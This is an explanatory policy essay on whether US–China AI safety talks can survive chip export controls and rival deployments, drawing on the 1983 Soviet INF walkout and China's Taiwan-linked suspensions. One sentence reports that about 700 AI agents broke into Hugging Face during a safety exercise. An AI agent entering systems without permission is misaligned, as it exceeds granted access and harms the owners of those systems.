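# US–China AI safety dialogue under rival deployments and chip sales

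## The talks, the chips and what counts as survival

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to hold talks about its risks. The Trump administration calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because it now says "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, shortened here to AI Dialogue. The two governments also agreed to set up an incident channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they have not yet defined how it would work.

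The United States and China compete while they hold these talks. Companies in both countries keep releasing stronger models, and the United States uses export controls (rules requiring a government licence to send listed goods abroad) to limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can get. The question is whether such talks continue when one side makes a large move against the other, and which political and institutional conditions determine whether they do.

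On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power through data centres in third countries. Three days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither side cancelled anything, which is mildly encouraging. But a summit that took months to prepare is much harder to call off than a meeting of technical officials, and those officials would have to make an incident channel work.

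### What the talks can contain

A dialogue here means a series of meetings between governments on a named subject, in which both sides expect another meeting to follow. What happens in the meetings can vary widely.

The least demanding option is for each government to explain which AI risks worry it and what it is doing about them at home. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that this "risk conversation" was the easiest to achieve. Sharing testing practice is more demanding, because officials who describe how they check whether a model can, say, break into a computer network would also reveal something about what they fear and how well they can detect it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would work on sharing test methods and on ways to warn each other of safety problems, according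 to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Warnings about incidents are harder still, because a government has to admit that something went wrong on its own territory. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested to VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Something similar happened earlier in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

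Governments can also issue joint statements, which put their reputations behind agreed wording. The two presidents did not issue even that on military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer than what Bessent described.

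None of this is a treaty, which would bind both countries under international law. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and it usually requires a party to give notice before leaving. Talks need no ratification or verification, so two governments that distrust each other can start them quickly, but either can also end them without notice by not answering a letter. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel reported by VOA that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

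### How the chip controls work

An American company that wants to send a controlled chip to China must apply to BIS for a licence. The applicant should expect a refusal if the review policy is a "presumption of denial". If the policy is "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application, with no promise of approval.

Whether a chip falls under control depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. The current definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

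TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. TPP is therefore the manufacturer's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the inputs. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. If a chip contains several processing units, their values are added together.

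The formula uses a chip's speed without "sparsity", the ability of many AI chips to skip over zeros in the data. Manufacturers often advertise the faster speed that sparsity allows, so people sometimes use the wrong figure.

BIS uses both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced processes. Without the density measure, a buyer could assemble many small, efficient chips, each below the TPP limit. For data-centre chips, the strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

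Two Nvidia chips recur throughout the dispute. One is the H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market to fit beneath these thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists its TPP as 2,368 and its density as 2.9, which puts it just over one per cent below the 2,400 TPP threshold and somewhat further below the 3.2 density threshold. The article labels those specifications "alleged", and an official datasheet is hard to find. A would-be buyer who asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, was told to try the sales team. But *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* cites a report by the research firm Bernstein that gives the same TPP.

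Nvidia's official specification lists the main version of the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. (Other published values of 15,840 differ only by rounding.) That is 6.7 times the H20's TPP, 3.3 times the 4,800 line and 9.9 times the 1,600 line. This is why the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, can describe the H200 as almost ten times over the threshold, while someone using the 4,800 line in the same rule gets a far smaller multiple.

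TPP also somewhat overstates what Chinese companies gain from the H200. Training a model takes both processing power and memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves on and off the chip. McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that bandwidth often matters more for running a finished model. The H200's large advantage over the H20 is in training, because the two chips have similar bandwidth: 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20 in the Tom's Hardware table and 4.8 for the H200.

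### Selling, refusing and closing side doors

"Chip sales" can refer to three American moves that Beijing has quite different reasons to care about.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for users in China and Macau. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, a company's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States, and the exports must not delay deliveries to American customers.

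Washington can refuse chip sales to China, and refusing disappoints Beijing but preserves the status quo. Trump declined to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip from its newer Blackwell generation, and anything above the January limits still faces a presumption of denial.

Washington can also close an indirect route. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even for chips delivered to its offices abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The November rule went further by covering rented computing power, which BIS had earlier advised was outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Closing a route takes away something Chinese companies were already using, and governments tend to protest more about losing access than about never getting it. This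 move will therefore probably strain the talks more than a refusal does, even when a similar amount of computing power is at stake.

The law lets BIS change its export rules without prior notice or public comment, so it can impose a new restriction at any time, including the week of a summit.

Chip rules concern what the other side may buy, while a rival deployment is one side's release or fielding of an AI model or weapon that the other sees as shifting the balance of power. Companies release models mostly for commercial reasons and on their own timetable, and people in the other country can read about a model or even try it the same day. Governments field military systems deliberately and often hide what those systems can do. Beijing can plausibly treat a model release as business, but it would find that harder with the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned US military body for AI and drones.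 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, days after the two governments had agreed on the AI Dialogue. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, a report for The Epoch Times, mentions the plan alongside Bessent's remarks on human control. The distinction between commercial and military deployments is less clear when an armed force adopts a commercial model, and in that case the adoption is the event to watch.

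### A scale for survival

People say that talks have "survived" when they mean anything from a handshake to a working hotline. To compare cases at all, one needs to ask the same things of each:

1. Do the two governments hold the next meeting on the schedule they announced?
2. Does the meeting have expert content, with people present who test AI systems or respond to incidents (or, in the older cases, who understand the weapons)?
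3. Do the talks produce something that somebody then uses?
4. Do they continue after a change of leaders or a crisis?

The first step for the AI Dialogue has a date, since the White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If two presidents who were going to meet anyway also talk about AI, that is better than silence but does not settle the matter. The third step requires a channel to have been used, so one that is agreed but untested does not count. According to VOA, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents in September, but in mid-November it was not yet operational and senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

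The steps get harder from top to bottom, but talks can pass a later step while failing an earlier one. For example, leaders may keep meeting through every crisis without ever including an expert. So each case needs a separate answer for each step rather than a single grade.

Talks can also fail in two ways. A government can announce a suspension, or the talks can stall, meaning that the next round doesn't happen and nobody announces anything. A suspension has a date, a stated reason and usually an implied condition for resuming, which makes it easy to find in the record and fairly easy to reverse. A stall has none of these. Each side can blame the other or scheduling, and for a while an observer can't tell the stall from an ordinary delay. A workable test is whether the promised date has passed without the two governments setting a new one. Any count of announced suspensions leaves out stalls,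 so it will make diplomacy look more durable than it is.

### When a government breaks off

In linkage, one side makes progress or contact on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett, in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages* (1979), argued that linkage can help negotiators reach agreement, because two deals that each favour one side can become acceptable to both when joined. The political scientist Ernst Haas, in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), distinguished tactical linkage, where a negotiator ties unrelated issues together for leverage, from substantive linkage, where the parties believe the issues depend on each other.

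Compartmentalisation is the opposite policy, in which the governments keep talking about one issue despite a dispute over another. Bessent was defending it when, according to Frudd, he told CNBC that the AI race and human control of weapons were "two very different" matters. The Shenzhen meeting looked compartmentalised too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned chips. But this is weak evidence, since the two sides may have argued about chips at length in private.

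Haas's distinction shows why chips and AI safety are hard to keep apart. If Beijing refused to hold safety talks until the US sold it chips, that would be tactical. But computing power largely determines how capable a model can be, so a Chinese official could also argue in good faith, as they could not with soybeans, that talks about the dangers of powerful AI must cover who gets to build it.

Linkage can also run the other way, when a government holds back a hostile move to protect the relationship. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed some chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Talks that continue because both sides have been careful therefore don't show whether dialogue can survive a hostile move.

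A government breaks off talks when it values the protest more than the contact it would lose. The protest can send a signal to the rival, show firmness at home, or provide leverage. Ending the talks means losing what they supply, such as warnings, information and the standing that comes with being consulted, and it might also damage other parts of the relationship. In late 2026 that wider damage could have been large. The two countries' October 2025 trade truce, which paused tariffs and some export restrictions on both sides, ran only to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. Neither capital had much reason to endanger the truce over a working group.

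A government loses little by abandoning talks that have little substance, but leaving them is also a weak protest because its rival loses little too. The side that wants the talks less can use them as leverage. If Washington is keen on an incident channel and Beijing is lukewarm, Beijing can threaten to walk away, regardless of which country leads in chips or models.

Stated this way, the rule risks being circular, because we would be inferring that a government valued the protest more than the talks from the fact that it walked out. The rule explains the walkout only if there is evidence from before the decision of how much the government valued each, such as what officials had said they wanted from the talks and what they had threatened.

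### Why look at missiles and Taiwan

Government AI talks between the two countries consist of only one formal meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and the contacts of 2026. That is too little to show what happens to such talks under pressure. Nuclear and military talks have run for decades, through changes of leader and several serious crises, and governments have faced the same choice in them between protesting and staying in contact. Historians also know far more about the motives behind those earlier decisions than anyone can yet know about those behind the decisions of 2026.

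The comparison has limits, some of them severe. Governments own missiles, and satellites can count the launchers, but private companies own most of the leading AI models. Anyone with the files can copy those models, and a new generation arrives within months. Nuclear negotiators bargained over limits on weapons, while the AI Dialogue so far promises only warnings and information, so there is less to gain from it and less to fight over. Moscow also did not depend on American suppliers for its missile force, whereas Chinese AI companies want American chips.

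The two older cases, the Soviet walkout of 1983 and China's suspensions of 2022 and 2024, also pose a selection problem, since talks broke down in both. They can show how a government comes to break off talks and what brings it back, but not how often talks survive a rival's move, because occasions when talks simply continued are rarely named or written about.

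## The Soviet walkout over NATO's missiles in 1983

In November 1983 the Soviet Union left its talks with the United States on nuclear missiles in Europe because new American missiles were about to arrive there. This is the clearest case of a rival deployment ending talks between great powers, but it is unusually direct, since the talks were about the missiles being deployed.

### An offer to negotiate, with missiles attached

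The dispute began in the later 1970s, when Moscow fielded the SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite a former Soviet official who said that a few party secretaries and the defence minister made that decision alone. The missile factories pushed hard for it and nobody consulted outside experts, so Moscow probably gave little thought to how the West would respond.

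NATO's ministers responded on 12 December 1979 with two decisions. According to their communiqué (NATO, 1979), they would station 572 single-warhead American missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing IIs, which are fast ballistic missiles, and 464 cruise missiles, which fly low and much more slowly. They also backed an American offer to negotiate equal, verifiable limits on both sides' missiles of this class, and promised to re-examine how many NATO needed in the light of "concrete results". This linkage was substantive, because the number of SS-20s affected how many missiles NATO thought it needed.

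The first American missiles would be ready in late 1983. Talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva only on 30 November 1981, so the negotiators had two years. Paul Nitze led the American delegation and Yuli Kvitsinsky the Soviet one. The biographical chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* recounts that Nitze suggested an informal compromise to Kvitsinsky during a walk outside Geneva in the summer of 1982. Neither government took it up.

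In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983), Ronald Reagan complained that Moscow had kept deploying SS-20s throughout the two years of talks. If so, the talks continued through a long Soviet deployment but ended with the first American one. Washington had good reason to be seen negotiating until its own missiles arrived, so its staying in the talks doesn't show that it was naturally more patient than Moscow.

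### Why Moscow said in advance that it would leave

Moscow wanted West Europeans to believe that accepting the missiles meant losing the negotiations. To influence their parliaments, it had to make that threat publicly before they voted. By the end of May 1983 the Soviet government had declared that it would respond to the deployment, and on 28 June the leaders of seven communist states announced that they would never let NATO gain military superiority. Moscow later used these warnings to blame the governments hosting the missiles, arguing in a statement that the United Nations circulated that they must have known a response would follow.

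The Politburo of the CC CPSU (1983), the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, discussed the missiles on 31 May, and a surviving rough draft of the minutes is unusually good evidence of what the leadership wanted. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, wanted to mobilise public opinion in Western Europe and America against the deployment. He also took up an idea from Willy Brandt, a former West German chancellor, that Moscow could propose merging the INF talks with those on long-range weapons. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko asked whether to continue the talks, and supported the merger because Moscow needed something new to bring to them. Andropov suggested inviting Britain and France as well, and Gromyko agreed, although he was sure they would refuse.

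Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov suggested offering to halve nuclear weapons, including British and French ones. When the prime minister, Nikolai Tikhonov, objected that London and Paris would never accept, Ustinov replied that in that case "our proposal will sound all over the world". Tikhonov assumed that NATO would deploy its missiles, and thought Moscow could now only explain its own position and expose the West's.

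Six months before the walkout, at least some Soviet leaders expected to lose, and they talked about the negotiations largely as a platform. That suggests Moscow already valued the protest more than the talks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from one session in which nearly everyone agreed with the chairman and nobody decided to walk out of the talks.

The protest also reflected Soviet leaders' real fear that the Pershing II was meant to kill them before they could react. Savranskaya and Blanton report that American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for that, and that the Soviets never believed them. Mikhail Gorbachev, who attended the May meeting and later led the country, described the missiles as "a gun pressed to our temple".

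### Why the threat failed

The threat worked best on people who already opposed the missiles. More than two million West Europeans had marched in October and November 1981, but the crowds did not keep growing. The British historian E. P. Thompson, one of the movement's best-known leaders, blamed the martial law imposed in Poland that December. Bukovsky Archive's *Poland*, which quotes him, was written by a Soviet dissident hostile to the peace movement. Thompson did not share that hostility, so his explanation deserves more weight than the rest of the book.

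In West Germany the campaign won over a large party, the Social Democrats, whose chancellor had supported the 1979 decision. But it needed a majority in parliament, and Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats, who were committed to accepting the missiles, won the election of March 1983. After that, Moscow would have had to change the minds of deputies who had just won on the opposite position.

Washington also made it hard for Moscow to blame the United States if the talks broke down. On 11 October the White House promised to keep negotiating after the first missiles arrived, and to halt or reverse the deployment if there was a fair agreement (Reagan Library, 1983). A West German who wanted both missiles and talks could therefore vote for the missiles and reasonably say that only Moscow was ending the talks.

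Threatening to leave the talks gave Moscow little leverage, because two years of negotiation had produced no agreement to limit missiles. West Germans were being asked to give up a deployment just to keep the talks going. If NATO had given way, Moscow would also have had much less reason to give up any SS-20s.

On 22 November, after two days of debate, the West German parliament voted 286 to 226 to accept the first nine Pershing IIs. Thirteen hours later, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, Kvitsinsky met Nitze in Geneva for 25 minutes and said that the Soviet side was "discontinuing the present round" and could not agree on a date to resume. The missiles reached West Germany within a day of the vote.

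Kvitsinsky's words alone would have allowed Moscow to return quietly, but Andropov ruled that out on 24 November with a statement calling further Soviet participation "impossible". He said Moscow would return if NATO restored the situation that had existed before the deployment. This turned an open-ended break into a formal suspension that Moscow could end only by getting the missiles removed or dropping its demand. A letter from the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee nevertheless claimed that the United States had broken off the negotiations. Reagan said the same week that he was ready to resume them at once.

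The break spread to the parallel Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which dealt with the long-range weapons that the two countries aimed at each other's territory. On 8 December the Soviet delegation ended the round without setting a date for the next. Moscow let these talks lapse over the missiles in Europe, although it had no new American long-range missile to protest against. It did so more quietly than it had left the INF talks, which it had formally suspended.

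### The hotline and the navies

Some contacts continued, and diplomats still met in both capitals. That September, Secretary of State George Shultz had kept an appointment with Gromyko in Madrid even though a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, days before. *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV, Soviet Union, January 1983–March 1985*, the official American history from the Office of the Historian, recounts that Shultz used the meeting to reproach Gromyko for the attack.

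The hotline also continued. The two governments had set up this direct text link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. In July 1984, eight months after the walkout and while no arms negotiations were taking place, they agreed to add facsimile equipment so that they could also send maps and other images.

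Cutting off a hotline makes a poor public protest because using one involves no travel or handshakes in front of cameras. A government also has more use for the link when it fears its rival more. The hotline upgrade shows that both sides wanted the equipment, but not that either would have believed the messages it carried in a real emergency.

The naval agreement is a better test because it required meetings. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years in which their ships had bumped one another and their aircraft had made threatening passes. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement bars ships from actions such as simulating attacks on the other side's vessels or shining lights at their bridges. Naval attachés in each capital pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet once a year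 to review the record. The agreement does not limit the size or weaponry of either fleet. Like the AI incident channel, it is meant to keep accidents from escalating.

These meetings were nearly postponed in 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes the argument in Washington. The head of the US Navy considered putting off the review due in Moscow on 12 May, and another admiral recommended that the Pentagon approve a delay of up to ninety days if the navy chief wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that Moscow might then claim that Washington had breached the agreement and demand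 to renegotiate it. He also pointed out that the yearly review existed so that the navies could complain about violations.

Cifrino won, and the delegation went to Moscow. The Americans instead showed their displeasure by declining the usual lavish outings. Their Soviet hosts were annoyed and kept saying that it wasn't the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. The hospitality stayed plain for the next few years. Earlier Soviet delegations had toured New York and Newport, but the 1981 delegation visited the Smithsonian and a home-and-garden store in Virginia.

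The meetings produced practical results, which the INF talks had not. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at a review. The US Navy changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman was praising a process his own department ran, but he could name changes on both sides.

The shooting down of KAL 007 strained the agreement more than the missiles did. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage, and Washington protested through the procedure laid down in the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "Cut it out" and said the Soviets did. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes another American admiral who found the Soviets very conciliatory at the 1984 review. The arms negotiators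 did not meet that year, but the naval officers met as usual and repaired some of the damage.

Moscow had less reason to boycott the naval talks than the other meeting. The naval talks had nothing to do with the balance of missiles, so staying away would have put little pressure on NATO. They also had supporters inside the Soviet state. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. The officers who attended could also see for themselves what they would lose by boycotting the talks.

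Even so, the naval meetings missed a date over a separate dispute. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, and Moscow neither apologised nor paid compensation. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger decided to drop the social events from that year's review. He did so over the Navy's protests and without consulting Shultz or the national security adviser, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*.

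The Soviets then stayed away without a formal explanation. It was the first time the annual meeting had not taken place on schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, though both governments called the talks important and said they would look for another date. Soviet officers had tolerated plain hospitality since 1980, so the lost dinners alone may not explain their absence. The naval meetings had therefore continued while the arms talks were broken off and faltered after the arms talks resumed.

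The meetings continued after the missed one. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports that delegations were still meeting nearly half a century after the agreement, though they skipped 2020 because of the pandemic.

### Back to Geneva after fifteen months

American officials spent 1984 trying to restart the arms talks. The main obstacle was Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, a programme announced in March 1983 to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Moscow feared that SDI would put weapons in space and upset a balance in which each side could destroy the other. In June 1984, Moscow proposed talks on space weapons alone. Washington replied that it also wanted to discuss nuclear missiles, and the talks never took place.

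Shultz and Gromyko agreed in Geneva in January 1985 to hold a single set of Nuclear and Space Talks, with separate groups for long-range weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space. The talks opened on 12 March 1985, more than fifteen months after Kvitsinsky had left his meeting with Nitze. Kvitsinsky also returned, this time to negotiate about space weapons (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1985).

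The simplest explanation for Moscow's return is that the boycott had failed, though this cannot explain why Moscow waited more than a year, since the boycott had been failing from its first week. The missiles kept arriving, no NATO government sent any back, and Moscow had already used its strongest diplomatic threat. Gromyko's agreement in January fits this explanation well, because NATO had not met Andropov's condition.

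Reagan's re-election in November 1984 might explain the delay. A government that dislikes an American president has reason to wait in case he loses, and little reason to keep waiting once he wins. In *East West Military Balance*, Durch and Almquist see signs that both Washington and Moscow were more willing to negotiate after the election. But the official history places Gromyko's meeting with Reagan in the months before the vote, and the Soviet offer on space weapons came before that meeting. Perhaps Moscow expected Reagan to win and started early. The election probably affected when the two sides closed the deal more than whether Moscow wanted one.

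SDI explains more of Moscow's return to negotiations. It gave Moscow something to gain from talks that the 1983 negotiations had not offered, and the June offer shows that Soviet leaders wanted talks about space before they would agree to talks about missiles. Because SDI gave the Geneva talks a new subject, and they also had a new name, Moscow could present them as a new negotiation and avoid admitting that it was returning to the one it had left. But SDI also delayed the return for much of 1984, because the two sides could not agree on how to include it. They broke the deadlock by agreeing to a format in which Moscow could discuss space and Washington could discuss missiles.

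A change of Soviet leader can't explain why the talks resumed. Andropov, who led the walkout, died in February 1984, but the Soviets did not return quickly under his successor, Konstantin Chernenko. Shultz and Gromyko agreed to new talks while Chernenko was still in power, two months before Gorbachev took over on 11 March 1985, the day before the talks opened.

Gorbachev influenced what the talks produced. Savranskaya and Blanton make a strong case that he moved Soviet policy away from its insistence on equal numbers, partly because he thought the arms race was ruining the economy. They also find that he had unexpected help from the Soviet General Staff, which drafted the disarmament plan he announced in January 1986. Its planners had concluded by the mid-1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would leave their own armies unable to advance.

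Gorbachev still tied the missiles to SDI when he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, he would agree to cuts only if both sides confined work on missile defences to the laboratory. He separated the two issues in early 1987, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December that year, just over four years after the walkout. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20s and Pershing IIs. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

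## China's suspension of talks over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024

When China has broken off talks with the United States, the reason has usually been Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory, though many of those talks were on other subjects. The Soviet Union left talks about the same missiles it was protesting against. China's record is therefore a better guide than the Soviet Union's to whether a dispute over chips could end talks on AI safety.

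### Eight exchanges in one announcement

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) reports that Beijing routinely objects to Taiwan's contacts with foreign governments but reacted to this visit with unusual force. The Chinese military began exercises in six zones around Taiwan, and Chinese officials told state media that missiles had flown over the island. On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added eight diplomatic penalties, which it announced in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).

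| Exchange | Penalty in August 2022 | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between regional military commanders | Cancelled | 10 September 2024, by video |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | 8–9 January 2024, in Washington |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Cancelled | 3–4 April 2024, in Hawaii |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | By the end of June 2024, when a large charter flight left for China |
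| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No clear public date |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | No clear public date |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | 30 January 2024, when a new working group met in Beijing |
| Climate talks | Suspended | 14 November 2022 |

The ministry "cancelled" the military exchanges and "suspended" the other talks, but the cancelled exchanges also resumed, after 17 to 25 months. Climate talks resumed after little more than three months, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali. The two presidents did not agree to resume military communications until they met in San Francisco on 15 November 2023, as Kuramitsu (2023) reports in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. Pelosi's visit was only part of the reason for that delay. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Beijing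 also resented US sanctions on Li Shangfu, its defence minister for much of that year.

The maritime meetings are the nearest Chinese equivalent of the Soviet-American naval reviews, since officers use them to discuss close encounters between their ships and aircraft. The Soviet Navy kept attending its reviews after the 1983 walkout, but Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings just as its own exercises were making an accident more likely. Beijing probably valued the meetings less than Moscow had valued the reviews. American forces patrol near China's coast, and Washington wants the encounters to be safe, while Beijing wants the patrols to stop and may see some benefit in leaving them risky. So a government may well give up talks about avoiding accidents if it thinks the other side gains more from them.

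The ministry did not cancel the telephone link between the two defence ministries. But when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart right after the United States shot down the balloon, Beijing declined the call. This matters more for an AI incident channel than any of the eight announced penalties, because it shows that a hotline can formally remain open and still go unanswered.

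### A single round of arms-control talks

Chinese and American officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before the San Francisco summit, for their first arms-control talks in nearly five years. Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for arms control, met Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control.

The two governments described the meeting differently. According to Kuramitsu, the State Department said the American side pressed China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to discuss practical ways of reducing risk, including in outer space. The Chinese foreign ministry listed more subjects, from the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and export control to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but not China's own arsenal. The right specialists attended, but they produced no specific result and announced no date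 for another meeting. A senior American official told Reuters the next day, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them".

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco that the consultations should continue. By January 2024, a White House official was publicly urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risk, according to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024). By that summer, American officials were complaining that China had declined a second round.

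On 17 July a reporter from China News Service, a state news agency, asked the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian about those complaints. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, Lin said that the United States had continued to sell arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests, and that this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations. He said that China had therefore decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round, and that the responsibility lay fully with Washington. He added that China would stay in contact on international arms control, but that the United States had to respect its "core interests" and create the conditions for dialogue.

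State Department spokesman Matthew Miller called the decision "unfortunate" the same day. He accused China of copying Russia by refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States, and said that this "undermines strategic stability" and makes an arms race more likely. Miller was arguing for compartmentalisation, which keeps arms control talks separate from other disputes, rather than the linkage Lin had just announced.

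In practice, the talks had stalled months before Beijing suspended them, and no one was still expecting a meeting when Lin announced the suspension. The announcement let Beijing explain its silence by blaming Washington.

### Taiwan or transparency

Beijing's explanation has some substance. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the sales Washington approved between the November round and Lin's announcement: $300 million of military electronics and support in December, $75 million more in February, $300 million of F-16 parts on 5 June, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions on 18 June. These total just over $1 billion. In April, Biden also signed a law providing $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. The week before Lin spoke, China penalised six American military companies and five executives over the sales, according to Prensa Latina. Beijing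 had responded similarly in January 2010, when it suspended military exchanges and postponed arms-control consultations over a $6.4 billion arms package.

But the arms sales do not explain the timing well. In August 2023 the Biden administration told Congress it would fund an $80 million arms transfer to Taiwan through a programme that normally serves sovereign states. This was the first such offer to Taiwan, yet China still sent Sun to Washington less than three months later. The White House was already waiting for an answer in January 2024, when it had approved only the first of the four packages.

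American officials suspected that Beijing simply did not want to discuss its nuclear forces, and it had good reason not to. AFP cites a Pentagon estimate that China had more than 500 operational warheads in May 2023 and would probably have over 1,000 by 2030, compared with about 3,700 for the United States. The weaker nuclear power gains more from secrecy, because an enemy that knows the number and location of its warheads can more easily plan to destroy them. Washington was also asking for openness without offering to reduce its own much larger arsenal. Chinese analysts went further in the Global Times article *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024), saying that the United States was still trying to contain China's development.

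Beijing did want something from arms control. It had proposed a treaty in which nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup* reports that American officials said in 2024 they would not "shy away" from discussing it. Beijing gave up the chance to press for that treaty in a second round of talks.

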